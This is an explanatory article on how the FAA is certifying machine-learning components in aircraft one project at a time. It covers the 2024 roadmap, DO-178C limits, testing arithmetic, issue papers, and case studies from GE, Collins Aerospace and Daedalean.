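# The FAA's incremental, project-by-project approach to certifying AI in aircraft

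## Why the FAA chose to learn from individual projects

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the US agency that certifies civil aircraft. Before a new or altered design can enter ordinary service, its manufacturer has to show the FAA that it meets the safety rules. For decades engineers have written the software in those designs line by line, and the accepted ways of checking it were designed for software written that way. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that matters most here, developers instead assemble examples of a task, and a training program adjusts thousands of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples, without anyone writing down how the model does the task.

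The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, is the agency's plan for AI in aircraft. "Assurance" covers all the work and documents that justify calling a risk acceptable. The roadmap sets no general standard for companies to meet. The FAA argues that AI takes too many forms and has too many uses, and that nobody has much experience of assuring its safety, so a single guideline demanding one type of evidence for every application "might not be feasible, usable, or appropriate". Instead, companies will bring individual projects to the FAA, starting with low-risk ones, and agree with the agency on the evidence each project needs. General guidance should come from the results.

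How much of this caution is necessary depends on where the existing methods fail, and that takes some explaining.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft system

The FAA's rules for airplane and helicopter systems and equipment are performance-based, meaning they specify a result and let the designer choose how to achieve it. The designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures do not create an unacceptable hazard. These requirements apply to pumps and computers alike, but they do not specify what evidence is sufficient. A company therefore needs a *means of compliance*, an agreed way to demonstrate that a design meets a regulation. This is often an industry standard that the FAA has already accepted.

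Engineers start with a safety assessment. They ask what would happen if a function failed or gave a wrong output, and they assign the effect to one of five hazard classes. The class determines the *design assurance level* (DAL), which sets how rigorously the company must develop and check whatever performs the function. For large airplanes, the hazard classes correspond to DALs as follows.

| DAL | Hazard class | What a failure could do |
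|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous | Cut safety margins severely, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| C | Major | Cut safety margins significantly, or add significantly to the crew's work |
| D | Minor | Cut safety margins slightly, or add slightly to the crew's work |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing that bears on safety |

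Software doesn't wear out the way a pump does, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate from wear. Its faults are design mistakes, present from the start, and no one can test every combination of inputs to find them. Aviation therefore accepts disciplined development, rather than a measured failure rate, as grounds for confidence in software, and it requires more discipline at the higher levels.

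For software, that discipline usually takes the form of DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. Under DO-178C, developers refine what the system must do into detailed requirements, write code to satisfy them, and test the code against them. They also keep a record, called traceability, of which item came from which, so that a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it or trace a piece of code back to the requirement behind it.

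### Where a neural network breaks the chain

In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025), Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific and technical advisor for AI, gives the example of a system that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. As an illustration, one requirement might be that the system must never recommend an altitude higher than the aircraft can hold at its current weight.

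In a conventional program, an engineer turns this into a more detailed requirement that the program look up the ceiling for the current weight and output the ceiling if the calculated altitude is higher. A programmer writes a few lines of code to do this, and a tester tries weights on either side of each step in the table. If a reviewer finds a line that doesn't correspond to any requirement, the developers have to explain or remove it, because it may do something nobody intended.

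Now suppose the company uses a neural network. Its developers collect a large set of flight situations (weight, wind, temperature, distance to go), each paired with the best altitude according to a slow calculation on the ground, and they train the network on these pairs. The network consists of many small units in layers, and each unit does the same simple arithmetic:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

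The x's are the unit's inputs, f is a fixed function, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. No single weight corresponds to the requirement about the ceiling. All the weights together produce every recommendation, and no engineer derived any of them from the requirement. The FAA describes the learned model as taking the place of the lower-level requirements. The designer can't derive the model from the higher-level requirements or show that it covers them.

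The code that runs a network is easier to verify than the network itself. *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*, a briefing by Pham (2023), shows that this code can be about a dozen lines of loops that multiply, add and apply f. DO-178C can establish that those lines carry out the network's arithmetic, but not that the network fits its training data or that its weights satisfy the functional requirements. A sound altitude network and one that recommends impossible altitudes to heavy aircraft could therefore run on the same verified code and differ only in their weights.

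The company can and should test the network's outputs, and it could also add a few lines of conventional code after the network to cap the altitude at the ceiling. But the cap takes care of only one requirement, and tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. A reviewer who has read a conventional lookup table has reason to expect that untested weights between two tested ones will behave the same way. For a network, the FAA points out, there is no information beyond the inputs and outputs that could explain what happens inside. In failure analysis, engineers normally list the ways a component can go wrong and trace the effects of each, but a network's abnormal behavior may not be identifiable beforehand. The FAA suggests that extensive stress testing of the network, with further tests of the system and the whole aircraft, may compensate for this.

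Some of this is already familiar to engineers. Pham drew an artificial neuron next to a PID controller, a standard device in control engineering that also multiplies signals by fixed numbers and adds them up. The comparison supports reusing familiar methods only up to a point, because a PID controller has just three such numbers and an engineer can say what each is for.

### Adequate rules, inadequate guidance

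The FAA expects the existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned models, but it does not consider the existing guidance for software and complex hardware adequate. These positions are compatible because the regulations cover whether the altitude system works and what happens if it fails, however the system is built. The guidance provided the usual way to show that a system meets the regulations, and that way is not available for learned models.

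Pham argues that a component's requirements come from the system around it, however the developer builds it, so verification should not depend on how it is built either. The Aerospace Industries Association, the trade group for US aerospace manufacturers, takes a similar position in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*. It opposes stricter safety requirements for AI than for a conventional system with the same risk, and wants new rules only where regulators find a gap in the existing ones.

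Pham's principle seems right about what a company must show, but it does less to settle how to show it. Much of the confidence that DO-178C provides comes from examining the inside of the software, while a method that works for any technique has to rely mainly on observing the software's behavior. The principle leaves open how much behavioral evidence is needed to make up for not examining the inside. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

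### From a committee's request to a roadmap

The roadmap began with a complaint about uncertainty from the aircraft safety subcommittee of the Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee, which advises the FAA on its research. The subcommittee's chair, Terry McVenes (2022), presented its request in *Subcommittee Report* on 14 April 2022. Companies were already working on AI for safety-critical uses, but the FAA's research plan funded only two activities on the subject, both in fiscal year 2024, and left two others unfunded. The subcommittee wanted to know in what order the FAA would release guidance on certifying systems at the various DALs, certifying models according to the type and source of their training and test data, and updating models in systems already approved.

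The FAA agreed, but pointed to a long-range plan on autonomy that it was preparing with NASA. That plan did not address the request, because an AI system that advises the crew is not autonomous, and an autonomous system may contain no AI. The subcommittee made this distinction when it repeated its request after a meeting in August 2022. It also said the roadmap should speed up deployment in lower-risk applications, according to the FAA's *Subcommittee Report* (2022) on that meeting. The FAA therefore got the idea of starting with lower-risk applications partly from its own advisers.

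The FAA hired Pham in June 2022. By April 2023 he was describing a "bottom-up" method of working with specific applications first and then generalizing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already published an AI roadmap in 2020 and technical guidance from 2021. Pham closed his talk with slides titled "History of SECOND", which showed the iPod following an earlier music player, apparently as a comparison to the FAA following EASA. The subcommittee had called other regulators' roadmaps vague and of no use to industry.

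The FAA discussed its drafts with industry in October 2023 and March 2024 (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). At the March meeting, NASA researcher Natasha Neogi said the lack of assurance methods was making development uneconomic, delaying adoption, and leaving risks that no one could measure or manage (Neogi, 2024, *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*). David Boulter, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, signed the roadmap on 23 July 2024. The Air Current reported that the agency released it quietly the next day at a meeting of specialists.

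The subcommittee got part of what it had asked for. The roadmap gives an order for the first matter, low criticality before high, but no date for guidance on training data or model updates. The FAA also presents the roadmap as part of a national framework under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the FAA's authority to certify aircraft does not come from it.

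### Seven principles, and the models that come first

The FAA bases the plan on seven principles. Three of them make up the project-by-project approach, and the other four mark out its territory.

One of the four confines the roadmap to safety. This excludes ethics in general but includes bias that affects safety, so the designer of a system that monitors pilots' health has to show that it works for all pilots. Another is that the FAA should use industry consensus standards where they suit aviation. A third is that everyone should treat AI as a computer or algorithm and never as a person, because calling AI a "copilot" blurs who is responsible, and responsibility stays with the designer. The advisory committee's human factors subcommittee supported this but wanted different wording, in comments that the FAA (2025) printed with its reply. The FAA had said it was avoiding "human-centric" language,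 but specialists use that term for design around the human user, which they want more of.

The fourth separates two kinds of model. Developers train *learned AI* before use and then freeze it, while *learning AI* keeps changing as the aircraft flies. A learned altitude network gives the same recommendation for the same inputs on its thousandth flight as on its first. Its supplier may record flights and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before it replaces the old one, which limits how often the network can be updated. If the networks kept learning in service, two aircraft that left the factory with identical ones could soon have different ones, neither of which the FAA had examined.

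The FAA is starting with learned AI because its design stays the same after approval, as certification requires. For learning AI, a company would have to assure the learning process itself and account for the chance that the model gets worse with experience. The FAA thinks this may require new regulations, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification. It gives learning AI a lower priority and expects it to remain at the research stage for more than three years. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that systems that keep improving during their operating life cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

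Under the remaining three principles, the FAA will use existing aviation requirements, processes and methods unless it finds them inadequate. It will introduce AI incrementally, project by project, settling the criteria with each applicant in documents called issue papers. It will gather experience first with lower-risk aircraft and lower-risk AI functions. Wes Ryan, a former FAA certification specialist, defended this method at an industry panel, contrasting it with trying to regulate every possibility in advance. "The FAA wants the industry to help teach the regulator through incremental certification," he said, in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*.

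While the FAA learns from early projects, the applicants have to commit money to a design before they know what evidence will be enough. The subcommittee complained of much the same uncertainty in 2022, and the FAA itself calls it a barrier to market adoption. The manufacturers' association still accepts this approach. It wants regulators to start with lower-risk applications and adapt their rules to what they learn.

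It is harder to know whether the lessons will apply to more critical systems. Testing that is enough for an altitude recommendation, which a pilot can ignore, may be far from enough for a function whose failure could bring down an airliner. That function might also need a different kind of evidence, not just more of the same. The FAA lists the step from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical ones among the questions that still need research.

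## Choosing a low-risk first project, and how far DO-178C carries it

A company with a learned model and no precedent can limit the risk of its first project in two ways. It can choose an aircraft and an operation for which society accepts more risk, or it can give the model a job in which mistakes do little harm. The first choice places the project on the *safety continuum*, which runs from scheduled passenger flights, where people expect the highest level of safety, to experimental research flights and drones. The second choice sets the DAL, which is based on the effect of a failure.

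The two scales interact. Losing control of an airliner is catastrophic, so a function that could cause it needs DAL A. For a small drone, the FAA thinks DAL D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control. Companies can also try AI in experimental aircraft without the assurance that the same AI would need in airline service. Elsewhere, the FAA suggests starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. It also wants the effort to match the risk, because requiring too much proof for low-risk projects would keep companies from gaining the experience they need for riskier ones.

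A function's DAL depends on what the aircraft and crew do with its output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) considers three uses for a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. If the system only shows the signs to pilots, who are still looking out of the window, it needs DAL D. If it warns the crew or brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, it needs DAL C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, it needs DAL B or A. An applicant can therefore lower the level by leaving more to the pilot.

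### What testing can show

Some arithmetic explains why it helps to start low. Suppose a function fails at random, on average p times per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is about e^(−pT). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p needs a failure-free run so long that a function failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

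e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

FAA guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, limits major failures on large airplanes to fewer than 1 per 100,000 flight hours and catastrophic ones to fewer than 1 per billion. Showing in flight that a system meets the first limit would take 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate in one year. The second limit would take 3 billion hours, or a thousand years of flying for a thousand such aircraft. If the company retrains the network during that time, the earlier hours will have been flown with a different network.

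*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reached the same conclusion about software in general. The arithmetic illustrates the limits of testing. In practice, software assurance rests on the development process rather than on such failure rates.

Experience in service can still count as evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a new aircraft type may make only about a thousand test flights before certification, but a hundred million or more flights over its lifetime. At first, regulators need only enough evidence to cover a small fleet for, say, six months. If nothing fails, that record supports a larger fleet for the next six. This resembles the FAA's plan. But the argument starts from some confidence, based on how developers built and checked the software, that it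 has no faults at all, whereas developers of a neural network expect even a good one to produce some wrong outputs.

### From a minor hazard to a number of test images

If some wrong outputs are inevitable, there must be a limit on how many are acceptable. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects that applicants will have to meet probability targets for learned components as well as DALs. Pai gives the example of a camera system that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft about "No Entry" signs. The pilots are still the main safeguard, so a missing warning is a minor failure, limited to 1 in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this allowance among the parts of the system, Pai lets the learned component miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

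The network examines 12 images of each sign, and a few lines of conventional code confirm the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. The component therefore misses the sign when the network fails on seven or more images. If q is the chance of failing on any one image, and the images are independent, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to 12

The target permits a q of about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 1 missed sign in 20,000. A network that fails on one image in ten is therefore good enough for this job. Pai calculates that it takes about 26,000 independent test images to check the network's error rate closely enough.

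The formula assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive images of a sign look alike, and a frozen network that misses a faded sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, a network could satisfy the one-in-ten requirement by failing on all 12 images of every tenth sign, and the system would then miss a tenth of all signs. Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He uses the formula to set the requirements, but wants developers to verify the component on realistic image sequences. By the 3/p rule, a company would need about 15,000 separate encounters with signs, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the 2-in-10,000 target. This is feasible, though it would take a lot of taxiing.

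### How far DO-178C stretches

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at DAL A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The drop from C to D matters for neural networks because many of the objectives dropped concern the software's internals.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, found that a neural network could satisfy all the DAL D objectives under certain assumptions. The network has to be frozen, and the conventional software around it follows DO-178C. Training takes place during system design, before software development begins, so the software engineers only write code to run the finished network. The network then counts as the low-level requirements. Its lack of traceability is acceptable at DAL D because only four of the standard's seven development objectives apply at that level,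 and those for low-level requirements begin at DAL C.

If the applicant classifies a network's weights as parameter data, a separate DO-178C category that includes configuration tables, developers must verify all the behavior the weights produce, even at DAL D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network. Their positive result comes more from DAL D's limited requirements than from any new insight into networks. The evidence that the network works comes from testing it against the top-level requirements.

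DAL C adds structural coverage, in which engineers run the tests they wrote from the requirements and record which parts of the code those tests execute. If no test reaches some part of the code, either the tests have a gap or the code does something the requirements don't call for. This check is useful for a conventional program with many branches, but a network's code has hardly any. Every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single random input can execute all of the code. The network's behavior depends on its weights, so engineers can't tell from 100% coverage which behaviors the tests have exercised.

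For the DAL C version of the sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues dealt with this problem by changing the system around the network. They used two networks with different architectures. Different people programmed them in different languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two results. If the networks disagree about the type of sign, or the boxes they draw around it don't overlap enough, the monitor marks the output invalid. With this protection, each network needs only DAL D.

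They analyzed 23 objectives that apply only above DAL D, leaving aside those for source code and for supporting work such as planning. They met 14 directly. For four that concern the compiled program, they tested the network model instead of the program running on aircraft hardware. They justified the remaining five, including those on traceability and structural coverage, by the architecture, which uses a second network and a monitor in place of examining the software's internals.

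This works only if the two networks rarely make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that when the required reliability is extreme, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately programmed versions fail independently. The limit for major failures, which applies at DAL C, is ten thousand times looser than the limit for catastrophic failures, so an experiment is at least conceivable there. The sign reader's developers did not report one, and they gave no figure for how often both networks misread the same sign. They set the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. One of the datasets they traced to their requirements contained 552 images.

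### Above DAL C

Those two studies marked how far the existing standard could go, and that limit has not moved much. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, still put it at DAL C, and only for selected applications. They consider the standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

One alternative is formal verification, in which a program proves mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a given range. Researchers have done this for small collision-avoidance networks, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes the method as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

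Christensen and colleagues take another approach for collision avoidance. Engineers can calculate the best advice for every situation on a fine grid in advance, but the resulting table is too large for the memory of current avionics. The researchers train a network to reproduce the table, check it at every grid point, and store the correct answers for the points it gets wrong in a small second table. On simplified versions of the real collision-avoidance system, their networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. With the second table, the system gives the right answer at every grid point and takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal maneuvers and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

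The guarantee covers the grid points but not the situations between them. It also depends on knowing the right answer for every input beforehand. A company may be able to list those answers for a function like an altitude calculation, but nobody can list everything a camera might see.

### Do the lessons transfer?

The main objection to the FAA's plan, that experience with simple advisory functions may not help with critical ones, still holds for camera-based functions. A function often gets a low DAL because a pilot is there to catch its mistakes, so its success does not show that anything else would catch them. Based on the testing arithmetic, a year of service in an advisory role could supply much of the evidence for a DAL C function, as long as the network and the conditions stay the same, but hardly any of the evidence for DAL A.

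The most direct test of the objection so far comes from General Electric (GE), whose researchers took one form of safety argument from a DAL D function to a hypothetical DAL A function, with FAA sponsorship. They used the Overarching Properties, an approach that the FAA launched in 2016 and developed with NASA. Instead of working through a fixed list of process steps, the applicant argues that the product has three properties:

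- *Intent*: the behavior that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the product.
- *Correctness*: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the product that the defined behavior does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) noted that the properties are too abstract to be a means of compliance by themselves. Someone has to work out what evidence would establish them for a particular kind of product. The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI, because engineers can't tell which parts of a network are needed to meet its requirements.

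*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes GE's modest first case, a battery that keeps an aircraft's flight recorder running for several minutes after a power loss. Two neural networks estimated the battery's condition and charge, which could reduce unnecessary charging cycles and maintenance. All the failures listed in the paper were minor.

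The second case is a system that steers an aircraft onto the runway centerline after touchdown. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) assumed DAL A to give the argument a demanding test. When they compared candidate cases, they gave the most weight to factors such as the AI's complexity, an existing implementation and the chance to publish, and none to the maturity of the verification evidence.

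In their design, three cameras on the nose and wings each feed a separate perception unit. Each unit has a filter that rejects images unlike the training data and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centerline. The flight management system combines the three estimates and directs the autopilot. A pilot can override it in one version, and the other version has no pilot.

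The network is a small, published model trained on simulated images from a single runway. Its developers reduced each image to 8 by 16 pixels. They trained one network on all lighting conditions and four others on one condition each. The table gives the error on test images.

| Test images | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained on that condition only |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
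| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

The network trained only on morning images had an error of 103 at night, so varied training data helped. Even so, the all-conditions network did several times worse at night than by day. The figures combine squared errors in position and heading, so they can't be converted into a distance from the centerline. GE's example requirements include calculating the angle to the runway but specify no accuracy, so there is no way to judge whether the night result would be acceptable. The developers tested the network on 26,396 images, by coincidence almost exactly the number that Pai calculated for a minor function. But they took these images one second apart on the same runway, so the images are far from independent.

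The hazard assessment found four catastrophic failures. The aircraft could lose its steering or steer wrongly, and the perception units together could supply no data or misleading data. Paul and colleagues identified two ways the network could contribute to these failures. Slight noise or distortion in an image could lead to a wrong output. A change in the camera or its calibration could make the images so unlike the training data that the filter would block them, leaving the network without input. They did not intend the list to be complete.

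The harder case forced them to change the argument in several places. Because the network needs heavily processed images, they added the assumption that images get exactly the same processing in training, verification and flight. They also had to define failure, since nobody expects perfect accuracy and a network that gives a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has never seen is not broken in the usual sense. They decided to treat any network behavior that can contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure of the network.

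The largest change concerned innocuity. A perception unit cannot detect its own errors because it has no other information to check its output against. The revised argument therefore allows protection to come from outside the learned component. That is why the system has three units and a new requirement that the flight management system announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

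That check is weaker than it looks because GE's design specifies separate cameras but not different networks, whereas the DAL C sign reader had two deliberately different ones. Three copies of one network could all make much the same error at night, and the system would detect no disagreement. The requirement also covers only the announcement, and in the version with no pilot, something still has to steer the aircraft afterwards. GE chose redundancy as a simple example and noted that other methods exist.

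The structure of the argument therefore transferred from DAL D to DAL A, after repairs that a minor function had not shown to be necessary. This partly answers the objection, because the low-risk case gave the researchers an argument to repair. But they did not supply the evidence the argument calls for, and they say they cannot yet rigorously validate it. They don't know how to define an abnormal image well enough to design the filter, how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents real operating conditions, or how to detect a network's failures in flight. They also cannot assign a failure probability to a network the way engineers do for a conventional sensor. Pai's method offers a start for a target of 2 in 10,000, but a target of 1 in a billion would again require billions of hours of testing.

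## Agreeing the evidence for one project: issue papers and special conditions

GE's researchers could leave the missing evidence for later because they were not asking the FAA to approve anything. A company that wants approval has to agree with the FAA on what evidence will be enough. They do this in an *issue paper*, which records a certification question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the resolution.

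### The four stages of an issue paper

The procedure comes from the FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2014), an advisory circular. Advisory circulars give general guidance on an acceptable way to comply but are not regulations.

An applicant doesn't need an issue paper if its way of showing compliance follows written FAA policy. That covers most conventional software, since a company can follow DO-178C. Issue papers are for significant questions, such as those raised by a neural network, which is a new technology that needs a new means of compliance and would set a national precedent.

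The FAA's project manager, a technical specialist or someone on its standards staff can propose an issue paper. The applicant isn't on that list, but the FAA encourages applicants to raise difficult questions early. The paper then goes through four stages:

1. The FAA employee who proposed the paper states the issue and gives the background.
2. The FAA adds its position.
3. The applicant replies in writing, and the FAA copies the reply into the paper, usually word for word. If the applicant declines to reply, the paper records that.
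4. The FAA writes a conclusion containing the final requirements.

The applicant's position may come before the FAA's when the applicant proposes a means of compliance outside written policy, as a company with a learned model generally must. The company then in effect writes the first draft of the standard it will have to meet. For state-of-the-art technology, the project manager must also involve the FAA's chief scientific and technical advisors. The advisor for AI is Pham.

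The FAA and the applicant may revise their positions several times. The FAA tries to reach agreement but can conclude without it. Once the responsible policy office approves the conclusion, it becomes the FAA's requirement, and an applicant who doesn't meet it won't get the approval. To change the conclusion, the applicant has to bring new information or a new proposal. The applicant also has a formal right of appeal under the FAA's *Order 8100.20*, which includes issue papers among the major milestones of certification.

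### When the rules themselves fall short

Most issue papers deal with how to show that a design meets an existing rule. When no adequate rule exists, the FAA can add a *special condition*, a safety requirement for one design, under section 21.16 of the Federal Aviation Regulations.

The FAA can issue a special condition only when the applicable rules lack adequate safety standards because an aircraft, engine or propeller has a feature that is novel or unusual compared with what those rules cover. It can't use a special condition to raise the standard for familiar technology. It can require only what is necessary to reach the level of safety that the existing rules were meant to provide.

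The FAA uses an issue paper to work out whether a certification project needs a special condition and how to word it. When the paper closes, the agency publishes the proposed condition in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It does so even if the applicant has promised to comply voluntarily, because the official list of rules for that design has to be complete. The condition applies only to that project.

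A June 2026 list from the repair-station association ARSA (2026) includes an ordinary example. Honeywell was modifying the Boeing 757-200 to let outside networks connect to previously isolated electronics. The FAA issued special conditions on protecting those electronics from unauthorized access. The conditions are public but apply only to Honeywell's project.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, so a frozen network should usually need only an agreed means of compliance. Learning AI is more likely to need special conditions, because the FAA thinks it may require new regulations.

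### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level network

The altitude network in Pham's example has a real counterpart at Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (who works for Collins), describes the project. The function, called Recommended Cruise Level, suggests the best altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that needs far more computation. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, the function is DAL D.

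Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said the company chose it to test the certification path rather than to offer a new capability, Autonomy Global reported from a 2025 industry panel.

Collins began with a white paper in three parts. The first described the network's architecture, its intended use and its *operational design domain*, the stated range of inputs and conditions in which a model is meant to work. The second explained how Collins collected and selected the training data and trained the network, including the tools and settings it used. The third gave test results to show that the trained network was accurate and reliable enough for an advisory function.

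Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year, according to Ford. This led to an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q, on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. The issue paper applies to several *technical standard orders* (TSOs), minimum performance standards under which the FAA can approve a piece of equipment separately from any particular aircraft.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network got no relief for being only one component in a larger body of software. EASA does not grant relief on that basis either. This need not rule out the method used for the DAL C sign reader, which relied on a second network and a monitor for protection.

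After an issue paper is approved, Collins still needs an authorization under the TSOs for the equipment, and whoever installs it needs approval for the altered aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention neither an equipment approval nor an aircraft flying with the network. They conclude that the project showed that novel machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". That goes further than the case they describe, which shows only that Collins and the FAA could agree on the evidence for one DAL D network.

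The agreement was a means of compliance. It could not have included a special condition at that stage, because special conditions apply to aircraft, engines and propellers, while a TSO covers equipment.

### Six characteristics of a model

At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model will reliably do its job. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them and explain that each applicant will have to turn them into requirements for its own system, then show that the finished system meets those requirements. The FAA's focus on the finished product is also why it has reservations about a draft industry standard that concentrates on the development process.

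The table applies the six to a cruise-level network. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from neither Collins nor the FAA.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the answers in the data used to build the model | Within 200 feet of the slow ground calculation in 99% of the stored flight situations |
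| Behavior | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | For weights of 40 to 79 tonnes, never above the aircraft's ceiling; for other weights, no recommendation |
| Expected error | How far off the model is likely to be in use | An average error below 250 feet in new situations |
| Level of confidence | How good the model's calculation is, in statistical terms | 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 recommendations are off by more than 1,000 feet |
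| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the recommendation by at most 300 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | At least 10 examples for every combination of weight, temperature, wind and distance |

A network that has only memorized its training examples will do perfectly on precision but badly on expected error, so the company has to keep some flight situations out of training and test the network on those.

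The confidence requirement determines how much testing that takes. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 independent new situations without an error of more than 1,000 feet would be enough, provided they resemble the situations the aircraft will meet in service. The FAA's definition is loose enough that it could also mean something else, such as a confidence figure for each recommendation, so an applicant would want to settle the meaning early.

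Sensitivity matters because the aircraft's weight is an estimate. The best altitude falls as weight rises, so a small change in weight should change the recommendation a little. If a 1% error in weight moved the recommended altitude by 3,000 feet, the pilot would see the recommendation jump around for no visible reason.

Suppose the company assesses data completeness by dividing weight into 20 bands, temperature into 10, wind into 15 and distance to go into 10. That makes 30,000 combinations, so 10 examples of each would require 300,000 examples. The slow calculation can generate all of them, though it takes computer time. Behavior outside the domain is also manageable here. If a faulty sensor reports a weight of zero, a line of conventional code can detect that the value is out of range and suppress the recommendation.

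The list covers what to measure but not the thresholds for passing. The thresholds depend on the function and its DAL, and the applicant and the FAA have to agree on them in the issue paper.

### Daedalean's camera systems

When the inputs are four numbers, a company can list what the network has to handle. This is much harder with camera images, as the FAA saw in a joint research project with the Swiss company Daedalean between September 2020 and September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting system, which guides small aircraft toward a runway. Daedalean wrote the report, which is not FAA policy, though one aim was to inform that policy.

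One neural network finds runways in a 12-megapixel image. A second takes a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the chosen runway and estimates six numbers that describe how the runway appears. Conventional software combines these numbers with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position.

The stated limits included daylight with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, at least 4 kilometers of visibility, a marked hard-surface runway, and a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles. A pilot can check most of these, but the limits don't cover everything that might appear in the picture.

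On 31 March 2021, FAA staff observed about twenty approaches in Florida, during two flights in a Cessna 182. On the first approach the system picked up the runway at 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. It also worked well on some runways that were absent from its training data. The failures were varied:

- In hard turns it lost the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds.
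- On two of four approaches to an unfamiliar runway, it also detected other runways, including a parallel one, failed to settle on the right one, and gave no guidance.
- A slightly wrong runway width in the database made it underestimate the aircraft's distance and height.
- In the evening, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect.
- While cruising between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

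Balduzzi and colleagues judged that the system had performed well and that they understood its failures. That judgment is fair for several of the failures. A faster computer should mostly fix the lost tracking, the final landing in poor light was well outside the stated limits, and giving no guidance is reasonable when a pilot is flying.

The river is more worrying, because the system reported a runway where there was none. An engineer who sorted training images by weather, light and distance would still have no category for rivers with two bridges. The design included a component to reject images unlike the training data, but it was unfinished and switched off for the flights, so they did not test whether it would have caught the mistake.

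Daedalean developed its first product, PilotEye, with the US avionics manufacturer Avidyne. PilotEye uses a camera and a neural network to detect other aircraft. Aerospace Testing International reported that it could detect a small Cessna at 2 miles. According to the journalist David Hughes, Daedalean had collected about 500 hours of flight video for it.

The product was to be DAL C, one level more demanding than the Collins function. According to Daedalean, the application for a supplemental type certificate, which permits a change to an existing aircraft design, was made in December 2021. The FAA issued an issue paper in April 2022, and Daedalean planned on certification in 2023. The planned date then moved to early 2025, according to Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*.

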